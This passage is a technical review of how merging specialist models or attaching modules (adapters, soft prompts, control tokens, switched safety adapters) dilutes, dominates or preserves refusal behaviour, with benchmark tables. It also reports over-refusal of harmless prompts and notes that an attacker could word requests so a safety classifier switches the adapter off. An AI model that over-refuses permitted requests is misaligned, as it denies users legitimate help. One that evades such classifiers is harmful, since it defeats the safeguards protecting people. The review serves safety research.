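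Mathematics performance fell more, from 79.0% on GSM8K for the specialist to 52.4% for the merged model, a loss of about a third. TIES scored about the same, at 53.0%, while plain task arithmetic scored only 13.1%. SafeMERGE avoided this loss in its paper's tests, but it started from a model that already had the mathematics skill and changed only some of its layers.

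## Merging a refusal specialist with other specialists

A developer can also train refusal as a separate module and merge it with specialists in mathematics, code or other subjects. Two studies from July 2026 tested this, with opposite results. In one, merging weakened the refusal module so much that the model refused few harmful requests. In the other, the refusal module dominated the merged model, which almost lost a second safety skill.

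### Diluted refusals

*Are we Merging the Right Models?* merged five specialists in mathematics, code, instruction following, multilingual text and safety. Each was a LoRA adapter trained on 10,000 examples. The base models were Qwen 3.5 with 0.8, 2 and 4 billion parameters. The researchers found the training length that gave each specialist the lowest error on held-out examples, then saved adapters at eight lengths, from a quarter of that length to five times that length. The table shows the merged models' refusal rates on HarmBench, in percent.

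| Method | 0.8B, highest | 2B, highest | 4B, highest | 4B, optimum length | 4B, five times the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple averaging | 8.5 | 12.5 | 25.5 | 25.5 | 6.0 |
| Greedy soup | 9.0 | 12.5 | 23.0 | 23.0 | 7.0 |
| Task arithmetic | 10.0 | 30.5 | 50.0 | 42.0 | 44.0 |
| TIES | 24.0 | 36.0 | 68.5 | 53.5 | 64.0 |
| DARE-TIES | 23.5 | 45.5 | 61.5 | 53.5 | 61.5 |

Simple averaging applies each of the five updates at a fifth of its strength. Suppose the full safety update raises the log-odds of refusing from −3 to 3, which takes the refusal rate from 5% to 95%. To first order, a fifth of the update raises the log-odds only to −1.8, a refusal rate of 14%, and half of it raises them to 0, a rate of 50%.

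TIES avoids some of this dilution because it averages only the changes that remain after trimming and agree in sign. If the safety specialist changes a weight by 0.5 and the other four barely change it, simple averaging gives about 0.1, while TIES keeps the full 0.5. The researchers suggest that refusal is a localised update like this. That would explain why TIES did best at 4B with specialists trained for three times the optimal duration, while simple averaging lost most of its refusals with longer training.

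The advice to train for longer does not always hold. *Model Merging* reports that merging models trained until they stopped improving worked no better than merging models trained for a single pass through the data. Its explanation is that a short update closely follows the direction that would help all the tasks at once, but a longer one drifts away from it.

The study reports no refusal rate for the base models or for the safety specialist alone, so some of the TIES-merged models' refusals may have come from the base models. The 4B model merged with TIES refused 51.5% of requests even when the specialists had a quarter of their optimum training. The rates are all multiples of 0.5%, which suggests a test of 200 prompts. If so, chance could explain the difference between 64.0% and 68.5%, but not the one between 25.5% and 68.5%.

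Tung, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran a broader comparison in *Signature-Guided Capacity Occupancy for Dense Expert Merging*, merging specialists in the same five areas with seven methods on three base models. On average, the merged models scored 16.8 points below the best specialist on safety, a larger shortfall than in mathematics (9.1) or code (9.5). Only the shortfall in instruction following was larger (23.0). The next table gives HarmBench scores for four of the methods, where higher is safer.

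| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Gemma 2 2B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple averaging | 38.8 | 76.5 | 81.0 |
| Task arithmetic | 39.4 | 76.6 | 60.9 |
| TIES | 43.1 | 75.8 | 76.7 |
| DARE-TIES | 40.3 | 75.2 | 77.6 |

TIES beat simple averaging by a large margin on Qwen 3.5 but did not beat it on the other two bases. The choice of base affected the scores more than the merging method did. The two instruction-tuned bases scored much higher than the third, probably because they had some safety training before the merge.

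### How selecting for accuracy can drop safety

Greedy soup builds a merge one specialist at a time and keeps each addition only if the merged model scores better on held-out examples. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* used accuracy as the score, and refusals do not improve accuracy. If adding the safety specialist lowers accuracy from 57.0% to 56.8%, greedy soup leaves it out, no matter how many more harmful requests the merged model would have refused with it.

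The researchers say this may explain greedy soup's low refusal rates. With 4B specialists trained to their optimum, greedy soup scored an average of 56.3% on the four accuracy tests, compared with 48.1% for simple averaging. A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore have chosen greedy soup, even though it refused slightly fewer harmful requests than simple averaging.

An average score across domains can hide a loss of refusals, even when safety is one of the domains. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore also report the worst result across domains in *Predicting Mergeability of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Updates*. They consider a merged model that keeps its mathematical ability but loses its refusals unacceptable for deployment, however good its average.

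Tung and colleagues' method, SigMerge, does the reverse of greedy soup. It measures how far the merged model falls behind the best specialist in each domain, then adds back some of the specialists' largest weight changes, with a higher limit for domains that are further behind. This recovered 56.3% of the average safety shortfall. It raised the safety score of the simple average on Gemma from 73.9 to 89.3, but only to 76.4 when every domain had the same limit.

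### A refusal module that dominates

In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) merged two safety specialists built on Gemma 3 1B, a small instruction-tuned model from Google. They trained one on about 9,000 examples from CARES, a set of medical prompts, to sort prompts into four levels of harm. They trained the other on about 262,000 examples from WildJailbreak to refuse harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safety training. Both were full fine-tunes, which can change every weight in the model, and each merge combined them in equal proportion.

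The table shows how often each model gave the right harm level, refused WildJailbreak's harmful prompts and refused its harmless ones, in percent.

| Model | Correct harm level | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.3 | 28.7 | 7.1 |
| Classification specialist | 77.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Refusal specialist | 0.8 | 88.0 | 26.2 |
| Simple averaging | 12.7 | 81.1 | 19.0 |
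| TIES | 0.6 | 82.2 | 25.7 |
| DARE-TIES | 0.8 | 85.3 | 27.1 |

The merged models kept most of the refusals, but their classification accuracy was below 25%, the rate expected from random guessing among four levels. They also refused 2.7 to 3.8 times as many harmless prompts as the base model.

The accuracy figures probably overstate how much the merged models forgot. The base model scored 0.3%, far worse than guessing, so it must usually have failed to give a usable label. A merged model that refuses to discuss a prompt would also score zero on it, even if it could still tell how harmful the prompt was. The test can't distinguish a model that lost the information needed to classify prompts from one that only stopped classifying them.

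An analysis of attention heads, the parts of the network that move information between words, suggests that the damage was widespread. The classification specialist needed 76 of the model's 104 heads. The merged models still needed between 49% and 65% of those 76, yet none classified well. Checking which parts of a specialist remain in use is therefore a poor way to tell whether its skill still works.

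### Update size and weight

The refusal update was four to five times as long as the classification update in every layer, and the two were almost orthogonal, with a cosine similarity of 0.011. Where their signs conflicted, TIES kept the sign with the larger total magnitude, which was the refusal update's sign in 73.5% of cases.

Yoshida, Naraki and colleagues (2025), in *DisTaC*, give a formula for the effect of unequal lengths. If two orthogonal updates have lengths a and b, their sum has these cosine similarities with them:

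a/√(a² + b²) and b/√(a² + b²)

For lengths of 4.5 and 1, these are 0.98 and 0.22, so the merged update points nearly in the direction of the longer one. Averaging the updates instead of adding them shortens the result but doesn't change its direction.

The same geometry may explain the dilution. The average of five orthogonal updates of equal length has a cosine similarity of 0.45 with each of them. The five Qwen specialists had training sets of the same size and the same learning rate, so their updates may have been similar in length, although the study does not report the lengths. Refusal would then have been one of five equal parts in the Qwen merge, but by far the larger of two parts in the Gemma merges.

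A simple average still contains half of each update, so the shorter update isn't lost just because it is shorter. But one update can outweigh the other when both affect the same choice. Suppose that, on a harmful medical prompt, the classification update raises the score for giving a label by 4, and the refusal update raises the score for refusing by 10. To first order, averaging reduces these increases to 2 and 5. If the base model had no preference between the two responses, the merged model refuses 95% of the time instead of giving a label.

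Choudhary and colleagues tested the effect of the size of the weight changes by retraining the refusal specialist on only 9,000 examples, which left far fewer large changes. With simple averaging, classification did not recover (10.5%), and refusals of harmful prompts fell to 58.8%. With DARE-TIES, classification rose to 20.0%, but refusals fell to 29.2%, about the same as the base model. The smaller dataset also weakened the specialist, which on its own refused 77.0% of harmful prompts instead of 88.0%. The size of the changes matters for DARE-TIES, but the experiment does not show that it caused the collapse under the other methods. A cleaner test would merge the original specialists after rescaling their weight changes to the same length, which the researchers leave to future work.

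Experiments with image models isolate the effect of update size somewhat better. Yoshida and colleagues fine-tuned a small CLIP model on eight tasks and raised the learning rate for one task at a time, which made that task's update five to seven times longer. When the updates were merged with TIES, average accuracy across the tasks fell from 74.0% to 59.1%. Shrinking the long update and then briefly training the shrunken model to reproduce the original's outputs restored accuracy to 73.1%. Shrinking the longer update worked better than stretching the shorter one. *Task Alignment* (2026), another study of image models, proposes a simpler baseline that rescales every update to the length of the shortest before averaging.

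Neither remedy was tested on refusals in these studies. Shrinking a refusal update without the extra training could easily produce a model that refuses too little.

### Safety in an orthogonal subspace

If long, overlapping updates cause the trouble, a developer could try to train safety so that it interferes with as little as possible. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (Mou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares LoRA adapters with full fine-tuning, both trained on about 4,000 disguised harmful requests paired with safe replies. The table gives the percentage of successful attacks on WildJailbreak and the percentage of correct answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test.

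| Model | Attacks, original | Attacks, full fine-tuning | Attacks, LoRA | MMLU, original | MMLU, full fine-tuning | MMLU, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 40.1 | 0.1 | 7.8 | 70.4 | 67.2 | 69.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 54.5 | 9.3 | 53.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 56.7 | 0.0 | 7.2 | 56.8 | 6.3 | 53.4 |

LoRA stopped most of the previously successful attacks with little loss of knowledge. Adding general examples to full fine-tuning protected the models' knowledge better, but more attacks succeeded than with LoRA.

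To explain the difference, the researchers compared the input directions that each update responds to most strongly with those that the original weights respond to most strongly. The largest similarity was typically below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full fine-tuning. The LoRA updates were longer than the full fine-tuning updates in most layers, but they changed the model's activations less on harmless prompts and more on attacks.

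A similarity below 0.1 is close to what chance would produce. Among random directions in 4,096-dimensional space, the largest of about 14,000 similarities would be around 0.06. The LoRA update therefore overlaps with the model's main directions about as little as a random update would, while full fine-tuning overlaps more. Adapters for code and finance had higher similarities and did more damage to general performance, which fits the explanation but does not prove it.

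A bigger gap for merging is that Mou and colleagues measured orthogonality only to the base model, not to other specialists' updates. Two adapters that both avoid the base model's main directions can still interfere with each other. They did add safety adapters in three successive rounds, each covering new types of attack. On Llama, the attack success rate fell from 18.3% to 1.5%, and MMLU accuracy fell by less than one point. But every round had the same goal, and they did not merge the adapters with a mathematics or code specialist.

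Orthogonality between the specialists would not have been enough either, as the Gemma merges show. Two updates that respond to exactly the same inputs can still have a cosine similarity of zero if they write to different outputs. Both then act on the same prompt, and later layers combine their effects. The skills would stay separate only if each update had no effect on the other's prompts, a condition Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues described as weight disentanglement. Harm classification and refusal cannot easily meet this condition because both have to respond to harmful prompts.

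### Refusing and knowing when to refuse

A merged model can keep refusing requests but lose the judgement of when to refuse. In an extreme case, full fine-tuning on refusals alone cut Llama's attack success rate almost to zero but also removed much of its usefulness. Mou and colleagues read replies from models trained this way and found that the models often refused harmless instructions. They report no over-refusal score for the LoRA versions, although the MMLU results rule out refusals on that scale.

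The HarmBench refusal rates for the Qwen merges have the same limitation, because a model that refused everything would score 100%. The 4B TIES merge did not refuse everything, since it solved 66.7% of the mathematics problems at the training length where it refused the most. But mathematics problems do not resemble harmful requests, and the study did not test harmless prompts that do, where poor judgement would be most visible.

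By a rough check, the merged Gemma model distinguished harmful from harmless prompts better than the base model did, although it refused more of both. Simple averaging raised the refusal rate on harmful prompts from 28.7% to 81.1%, an increase of 2.37 in log-odds. If merging had simply made the model more inclined to refuse, the log-odds of refusing harmless prompts would have risen by about the same amount, taking the refusal rate from 7.1% to about 45%. It actually rose to 19.0%.

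The merged model lost the ability to report degrees of harm. A medical assistant may need this ability to answer mildly risky questions with a warning and refuse only the dangerous ones. The classification specialist could grade the prompts but refused almost none of the harmful WildJailbreak requests, so it had not learned to act on its grades. Neither specialist had been trained to connect grading with refusal, and averaging their weights provided no examples of how to do so.

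## Attaching independently trained modules to a frozen model

Merging combines all the specialists into one set of weights, where one can dilute or dominate another. A developer can instead freeze the base model, leaving its weights unchanged, and attach each module separately. Detaching the modules restores the original model, including any safety training it had. But the model can behave quite differently while the modules are attached.

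### Joining four experts as prompts

In *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) attach modules through the model's input. They start with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that earlier researchers had fine-tuned on example answers. Those researchers had also used reinforcement learning to turn copies of it into experts in mathematics, code, science and instruction following.

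Each expert becomes a soft prompt, a list of 256 learned vectors that sits in the system message, where the vectors for ordinary words would go. To train one, the researchers have the expert answer questions from its own domain and keep the answers that pass an automatic check. Training then adjusts only the 256 vectors, so that the frozen base model is more likely to produce the expert's answer when given the soft prompt and the question. A developer combines the four experts by placing their soft prompts one after another, with no further training.

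When soft prompts are combined, one may follow up to three others that were not present during its training. To prepare for this, the researchers put 128 to 256 tokens of text from the domain's other questions before the soft prompt in half of the training examples. They leave out this random prefix when the model is in use. With the same optimiser and prompt order, training with the prefix raised the combined model's average score from 64.50 to 66.60.

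With a better optimiser and the default order, the average score across four tests rose from 50.41 for the base model to 67.83. Multi-teacher distillation, which trains the weights of a single model to imitate all four experts, reached 67.79. The prompts still affected one another. Adding the code prompt lowered the instruction-following score from 66.71 to 64.58, and then adding the mathematics prompt raised it to 68.42.

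### Refusals and truthfulness with the prompts attached

Zhang and colleagues also ran XSTest and TruthfulQA, which none of the prompts had been trained for. The table gives the scores in percent.

| Model | XSTest | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 80.4 | 64.6 |
| Four soft prompts | 88.2 | 64.2 |
| Experts merged with TIES | 82.4 | 63.7 |
| Multi-teacher distillation | 84.2 | 61.0 |
| LoRA adapters merged with task arithmetic | 85.1 | 63.8 |

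The soft prompts did best on XSTest and lost the least truthfulness. Their truthfulness score fell by 0.4 points, which is about three of the test's 817 questions, too few to matter. Distillation lost 3.6 points, or about 29 questions.

The XSTest result is harder to interpret because a single accuracy score combines how often the model answers safe requests and how often it refuses unsafe ones, as judged by the classifier Qwen3Guard. Suppose all 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts count equally. A base model that answers 182 safe prompts and refuses 180 unsafe ones would score 80.4%, and a composed model that answers 245 safe prompts and refuses 152 unsafe ones would score 88.2%. The score would rise by 7.8 points while the refusal rate on unsafe requests fell from 90% to 76%.

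The model may have improved on both safe and unsafe prompts, or it may have shifted towards answering everything, which skill modules can cause. Separate scores for the two kinds of prompt would show which happened.

The experiment also provides little evidence about strong safety training. It used one base model, which the researchers do not describe as safety-trained. The safety-related scores cover only all four prompts together, so they don't show whether one prompt weakened refusals and another restored them. In their impact statement, Zhang and colleagues warn that freezing the base does not guarantee that a prompt, or a combination of prompts, preserves safety. They add that their XSTest results cover only refusals of the requests tested.

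*Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) also supports the warning. It compared ways of fine-tuning instruction-tuned models by training only a few parameters. LoRA and another kind of adapter generally preserved or improved safety, while two kinds of learned prompt more often reduced it. The results also depended on the base model, with Llama's safety more robust than Mistral's or Gemma's. All of these methods freeze the original weights, so freezing can't explain why some models stayed safer than others.

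### Why unchanged weights can produce changed behaviour

A soft prompt can change a frozen model's reply because the reply depends on the input as well as the parameters. In each attention layer, a token combines information from earlier positions in proportion to attention weights, which a softmax makes add up to one. Suppose the exponentials of the attention scores add up to 6 for the user's request and 4 for the rest of the text, so the request gets 60% of the attention. If the developer attaches a soft prompt whose exponentials add up to 10, the request's share falls to 30%, and the next layer receives different activations.

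Zhang and colleagues traced this effect in a mathematics prompt for a larger model, GPT-OSS. The prompt closed 86.8% of the gap, measured by KL divergence, between the base model's next-token predictions and the expert's. It kept 80% of its effect when only the reply tokens could attend to it, and 33% when only the input tokens could. Most of the effect therefore came from the model attending to the prompt while generating its reply.

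The soft prompt made the model question and check its intermediate results more often. Written instructions to do the same closed at most 2.1% of the gap. Translating the soft prompt into words would not have revealed this effect. Across six models, at least 84% of the learned vectors were still closest to the word they started from, although in five of the models they had moved far from it. A developer who receives a soft prompt from someone else therefore has to test it to learn what it does.

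Freezing earlier modules doesn't preserve their effects when new ones are added. Zhang and colleagues trained each new prompt with the earlier ones frozen behind it. Adding the science prompt lowered the instruction-following score from 66.71 to 52.71, even though the instruction-following prompt was frozen. Training the prompts independently gave a higher average score at every stage.

For adapters, the difference between attaching and merging can disappear altogether. If W₀ is a frozen weight matrix, x is its input, and ΔW₁ and ΔW₂ are two LoRA updates, then

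W₀x + ΔW₁x + ΔW₂x = (W₀ + ΔW₁ + ΔW₂)x

A developer can attach separate LoRA updates to a frozen base model or merge them into its weights by task arithmetic at full strength. Apart from rounding, the two resulting models compute the same function, so they refuse the same requests. Any loss of safety from the full-strength merge would therefore also occur if the updates were kept separate.

### Adding adapter outputs

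In *Output Composability of QLoRA PEFT Modules for Plug-and-Play Attribute-Controlled Text Generation*, Lorandi and Belz (2026) tested this kind of sum on three base models. They trained adapters to write text with a requested sentiment or topic, then combined them by summing their outputs, averaging their outputs, or averaging their weights. They used classifiers to measure how often the text had the requested property.

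Summing the adapters worked best overall. With three sentiment adapters attached, the model beat each dataset's specialist adapter in seven of nine comparisons. On Llama 3.1, the sum averaged 94.7% across the three datasets, compared with 92.3% for the best single adapter.

Averaging the weights did worse, partly because of how the researchers did it. Instead of averaging the complete LoRA updates AB, they averaged the A matrices and the B matrices separately. For two adapters this gives

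½(A₁ + A₂) × ½(B₁ + B₂) = ¼(A₁B₁ + A₂B₂ + A₁B₂ + A₂B₁)

The last two terms pair matrices that were never trained together, and each original update keeps only a quarter of its strength. With five adapters, each update would keep 4%, compared with 20% if the complete updates were averaged. A refusal adapter would have almost no effect at 4% strength.

Combining different goals was harder. When asked for a particular sentiment and topic together, Llama 3.1 without adapters succeeded 20.0% of the time. Summing one sentiment adapter and one topic adapter, each trained on a mixture of datasets, raised this to 26.8%. Summing five adapters, three for sentiment and two for topic, raised it only to 20.8%. The five together controlled sentiment much better than the base model did, but controlled topic worse on all three sets of prompts. On Mistral, the same combination improved both, so the result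 depends on the model.

Lorandi and Belz point out that the adapters' total contribution grows with their number, which risks lowering performance. In Zhang and colleagues' LoRA comparison, four adapters merged at full strength scored 56.1 on code, below the base model's 58.6. At half strength they scored 63.1 on code, but the instruction-following score fell from 69.9 to 62.5. Lorandi and Belz used base models without safety training and did not test refusals.

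### Exact removal and amplification

Ekin, Choi and Jie (2026), in *LARA*, insert modules between a model's layers. A model passes a running list of numbers, the residual stream, from layer to layer, and each layer adds its own contribution. A LARA module reads the stream h and adds a small correction:

h ← h + γ × (α/r) × W↑W↓ LN(h)

W↓ compresses the stream to r numbers, and W↑ expands the result back to the original width. LN is a normalisation step and α is a fixed scale. Training uses γ = 1. If the developer removes the module or sets γ to zero, the model's computation is bit-for-bit identical to the frozen base's.

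Because the base model is frozen, a developer who finds that a medical module weakens refusals can easily detach it and return to a model whose safety tests still apply. Those tests were run without the module, so they don't show whether the combined system is safe.

Ekin and colleagues trained modules for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on code, then varied γ and measured perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts the test text better. The table compares modules at six layers with a single module at a middle layer.

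| Strength γ | Perplexity, six layers | Perplexity, one layer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.34 | 5.34 |
| 0.5 | 2.01 | 2.34 |
| 1 | 1.71 | 1.96 |
| 1.5 | 2.49 | 2.12 |
| 2 | 7.31 | 2.72 |
| 3 | 219.37 | 5.51 |

A perplexity of 1.71 means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of 58%. At a perplexity of 219, that probability is below 0.5%, so the model can no longer predict code. Ekin and colleagues don't fully explain the effect, but they suggest it builds up across the layers because each later module receives a stream that earlier modules have already shifted too far.

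Stacking similar modules can have much the same effect as setting γ = 3, a value a developer might never choose. Attaching three identical copies of an adapter and summing their outputs at each layer is the same as tripling the adapter's strength. Two public coding modules trained on similar data could push the model in nearly the same direction, making their combined effect too strong even if each works well alone.

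LARA can also keep several behaviours attached at once. For each token, a small router assigns the behaviours weights that add up to one, and the model adds their corrections in those proportions, so the total correction doesn't grow with the number of behaviours. With seven behaviours attached, the six fine-tuned ones kept 87% to 99% of their performance, measured by perplexity.

Routing would create a different problem for a safety module. One of the seven behaviours came from training on people's preferences between replies. On tokens where another behaviour had the largest weight, the router gave this one an average weight of 0.13 for general instructions but only 0.03 for mathematics and medicine. If it treated a safety module the same way, a harmful medical question would activate the medical module, but the safety module would get almost no weight. Ekin and colleagues measured only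 perplexity and preference accuracy, so the effect on refusals is unknown.

### Attaching a guard as a soft prompt

The attached module can also supply the safety behavior. *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings* (Alfarra, Pinneri and colleagues, 2026) starts with a system of two models. One writes a reply, and a guard model replaces it with a standard refusal if it looks unsafe. This works well but needs more computing resources than many phones have, so the researchers train about 100 soft-prompt vectors to make the first model imitate the whole system. The vectors are meant to leave safe replies alone and turn unsafe ones into refusals.

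The paper also proves that, for any score between −1 and 1, the average under the prompted model differs from the average under the guarded system by at most twice the total variation distance between their replies. The chance of a harmful reply differs by at most the distance itself, so if the distance on some request is 0.05, the prompted model gives a harmful reply at most 5 percentage points more often than the guarded system does.

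The bound is useful only when the distance is known and small. Training reduces the distance on average over the training prompts, but an unusual request could have a much larger one. The bound also covers only one soft prompt on one base model. Attaching a mathematics module changes the model's replies, which would require measuring the distance again.

On HarmBench, the soft prompt improved safety by about 20% on two of the base models, as scored by a larger guard model. It did better than LoRA adapters with the same number of parameters. It also made the model somewhat less useful. On a phone, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 52.2% to 49.6%, and the share of prompts whose instructions the model fully followed fell from 58.4% to 53.5%. Neither test measures refusals of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

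A soft prompt can strengthen or weaken refusals depending on its training objective. Alfarra and colleagues trained their prompt specifically to refuse, so their result need not contradict *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, which found learned prompts worse for safety than adapters.

### Switching safety on when a request looks harmful

A safety module that is always active can make a model worse at ordinary tasks. Krishna, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment*, avoid most of this cost with two attached modules. Both read the frozen model's activations without changing them. One classifies the user's request as safe or unsafe, and the other predicts its own logits for the next token. The combined policy is

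softmax(λ × base logits + (1 − λ) × safety adapter's logits)

If the classifier labels the request safe, λ is 1 and the base model replies exactly as it would alone. If it labels the request unsafe, λ falls to a lower value, which was 0 in the main test, so the adapter generated every token.

The Apple researchers tested this on Zephyr-7B, a model with no explicit safety training. They tried two adapters, a small network that runs beside the base model and a fine-tuned copy of the base model's last two layers. StrongREJECT scores how harmful and useful the replies to harmful requests are, so lower is safer. JailbreakBench gives the percentage of safe replies to 100 harmful prompts. MT-Bench measures conversation quality.

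| Model | StrongREJECT | JailbreakBench | MT-Bench | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.58 | 15 | 7.07 | 51.2 |
| Ordinary safety training with LoRA | 0.04 | 66 | 6.37 | 46.0 |
| Switched, small network | 0.04 | 74 | 6.89 | 48.7 |
| Switched, copied layers | 0.11 | 55 | 7.07 | 50.2 |

The switched small network was about as safe as ordinary safety training and kept more of the model's abilities, with less than 2% extra computation. Poor writing may explain some of its low StrongREJECT score, because the test also scores unhelpful replies low. Without the switch, giving this adapter most of the weight quickly lowered the MT-Bench score.

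Safety now depends heavily on the classifier. Suppose the model gives safe replies to 95% of harmful requests with the adapter on and 15% with it off. If the classifier misses one harmful request in ten, the system gives safe replies to 87% overall. An attacker could also look for wording that the classifier labels safe, which would turn the adapter off. Krishna and colleagues suggest changing λ gradually with the classifier's confidence instead of switching the adapter fully on or off.

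The design limits over-refusal in the same way. When the classifier passes a harmless request, the reply comes from the base model alone, so new refusals can come only from harmless requests that the classifier wrongly flags. The researchers measured the loss of general ability but did not run an over-refusal test such as XSTest, where these mistakes would be most likely.

Krishna and colleagues combined only these two safety modules. Adding a skill through a soft prompt or a LoRA adapter would change the activations that the classifier reads, so the classifier might miss requests that it used to catch. A skill module that acts only on the logits would avoid this problem, but it could still outweigh the safety adapter if a program added their scores.

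### Safety rules as control tokens

Some developers want different rules for different users, such as refusing to discuss gambling or alcohol with children. *MOSAIC* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) represents each rule as a set of fewer than ten learned vectors, called control tokens. The developer places the tokens for the active rules before the user's request and leaves the model frozen.

The researchers wrote rules for five subjects: addiction, alcohol, betting, horror and sex. They tested with requests that mainstream models normally answer, so every refusal of a forbidden subject had to come from the tokens. The table shows results, in percent, for Llama 3.1 8B with one or four active rules. Over-refusal means refusing a request that no active rule forbids.

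| Method | Forbidden requests refused, one rule | Over-refusal, one rule | Forbidden requests refused, four rules | Over-refusal, four rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | 76.7 | 10.2 | 44.5 | 13.9 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 99.4 | 7.3 | 98.9 | 6.1 |
| MOSAIC, two tokens per rule | 99.8 | 7.1 | 100.0 | 5.9 |
| MOSAIC, five tokens per rule | 99.8 | 4.3 | 100.0 | 1.8 |

MOSAIC refused nearly every forbidden request, and it refused fewer permitted requests than the other methods did. Over-refusal fell as more rules became active, perhaps because there were fewer permitted subjects left for the model to confuse with forbidden ones. MMLU accuracy, a measure of general knowledge, hardly changed, at 55.1% compared with 55.2% for the base model.

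Part of the success comes from penalising unnecessary changes during training. For requests that no active rule forbids, the penalty is the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the tokens. The developer of a skill module could use the same penalty to protect refusals by including harmful requests in the training data and training the module to match the safe base model on them.

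The tokens work together because they were trained together. When Peng and colleagues trained each rule's tokens separately, the model refused only about 50% of forbidden requests with two active rules and 33% with three. Those rates are what you would expect if only one rule worked at a time, and the researchers suggest that one set of tokens dominates the others.

Zhang and colleagues' separately trained prompts combined much better than MOSAIC's tokens, probably because MOSAIC's rules require opposite responses to the same request. The alcohol tokens should let the model answer a question about betting, while the betting tokens should make it refuse. A mathematics prompt and a science prompt rarely conflict so directly, but a safety prompt might conflict this way with a skill prompt that makes the model answer every request.

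Training on every combination of rules quickly takes a lot of compute, since even five rules have 31 combinations. Peng and colleagues instead set a fixed amount of training for each number of active rules and divide it among the combinations of that size. They can also add rules later without retraining all the old ones. They started with two rules on Llama 3.1 and added two more, one at a time. The model still refused 99.8% of forbidden requests, with over-refusal at 2.8%.

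These tests used fixed requests from the same collection as the training data, and the forbidden subjects were milder than those in HarmBench. They show that a frozen model can follow several attached rules at once, but not whether the rules would hold against an adaptive attacker or when combined with a skill module from another developer.

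## Merging models trained separately for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness

Most merging experiments so far have measured refusals, and few have measured honesty. *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) compared merging models trained separately for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness with training one model on all the data.

### Five models from ten datasets

The researchers started with two instruction-tuned models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They trained five copies of each with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of replies to raise the probability that a model gives the better one. Three copies were each trained for a single aim (helpfulness, honesty or harmlessness). Some of the ten datasets rate replies on two aims at once, so a fourth copy was trained for helpfulness with honesty and a fifth for helpfulness with harmlessness.

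The helpfulness score combines eight tests of knowledge, mathematics, code and conversation. The honesty score is the share of HaluEval-Wild replies that contain no invented information. The harmlessness score is the average of the share of safe replies to 1,817 harmful SaladBench prompts and a score on 1,319 OR-Bench prompts. The paper calls the OR-Bench result a refusal score, but it must be the share of harmless prompts that the model answers. Higher is better, and Mistral scores far above Llama, which fits Cui and colleagues' finding that Mistral models accept most prompts.

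The table shows the effect of each kind of training before any merging, in percent.

| Training aim | Llama, HaluEval-Wild | Llama, SaladBench | Llama, OR-Bench | Mistral, HaluEval-Wild | Mistral, SaladBench | Mistral, OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base) | 53.5 | 91.2 | 27.0 | 62.2 | 78.1 | 74.7 |
| Helpfulness | 55.0 | 89.8 | 42.1 | 60.6 | 74.8 | 80.7 |
| Honesty | 54.7 | 92.2 | 22.0 | 65.2 | 84.0 | 60.8 |
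| Harmlessness | 53.3 | 92.4 | 27.9 | 59.0 | 85.4 | 69.5 |
| Helpfulness and honesty | 56.0 | 90.9 | 39.8 | 61.3 | 78.7 | 77.2 |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness | 54.5 | 90.3 | 58.9 | 50.6 | 79.8 | 86.1 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that helpfulness training benefits all three aims, while honesty and harmlessness training weaken each other. The separate scores that make up the harmlessness average are less clear-cut. Honesty training made both models safer on harmful prompts and lowered the average only because the models also refused more harmless prompts. Helpfulness training made both models slightly less safe on SaladBench, but this didn't show in the average because they also answered more harmless prompts.

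Many of the honesty differences are also small. HaluEval-Wild has 500 queries, so two models' scores can differ by about six points by chance. The clearest conflict is on Mistral, where training for helpfulness and harmlessness together cut the score from 62.2% to 50.6%, which means about 58 more replies contained invented information.

### Merging compared with mixing the data

The researchers compared 12 existing merging methods and one of their own, RESM, with three ways of mixing the data. The best of the three, Hummer, filters out conflicting preference data. Breadcrumbs, one of the merging methods in the next table, removes the smallest and largest weight changes before merging. DELLA drops changes at random, with a probability that depends on their size.

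| Method | Llama, HaluEval-Wild | Llama, SaladBench | Llama, OR-Bench | Mistral, HaluEval-Wild | Mistral, SaladBench | Mistral, OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 53.5 | 91.2 | 27.0 | 62.2 | 78.1 | 74.7 |
| Mixed data (Hummer) | 55.6 | 92.1 | 50.1 | 62.1 | 81.9 | 75.3 |
| Simple averaging | 57.8 | 91.7 | 41.5 | 60.6 | 81.5 | 72.9 |
| Task arithmetic | 57.3 | 91.4 | 28.3 | 61.0 | 83.9 | 71.0 |
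| TIES | 54.3 | 89.1 | 29.1 | 58.7 | 82.2 | 81.1 |
| Breadcrumbs | 59.3 | 91.6 | 44.9 | 60.2 | 83.9 | 70.9 |
| DELLA-TIES | 54.0 | 88.0 | 70.0 | 56.1 | 82.0 | 84.3 |
| TSVM | 56.2 | 89.4 | 67.8 | 61.1 | 83.3 | 78.5 |
| RESM | 58.2 | 89.9 | 69.3 | 61.5 | 84.3 | 80.3 |

Helpfulness rose slightly. On Llama it went from 58.8 to 59.6 with RESM and 60.4 with Hummer, and on Mistral it went from 41.7 to 43.2 with RESM and 42.5 with Hummer.

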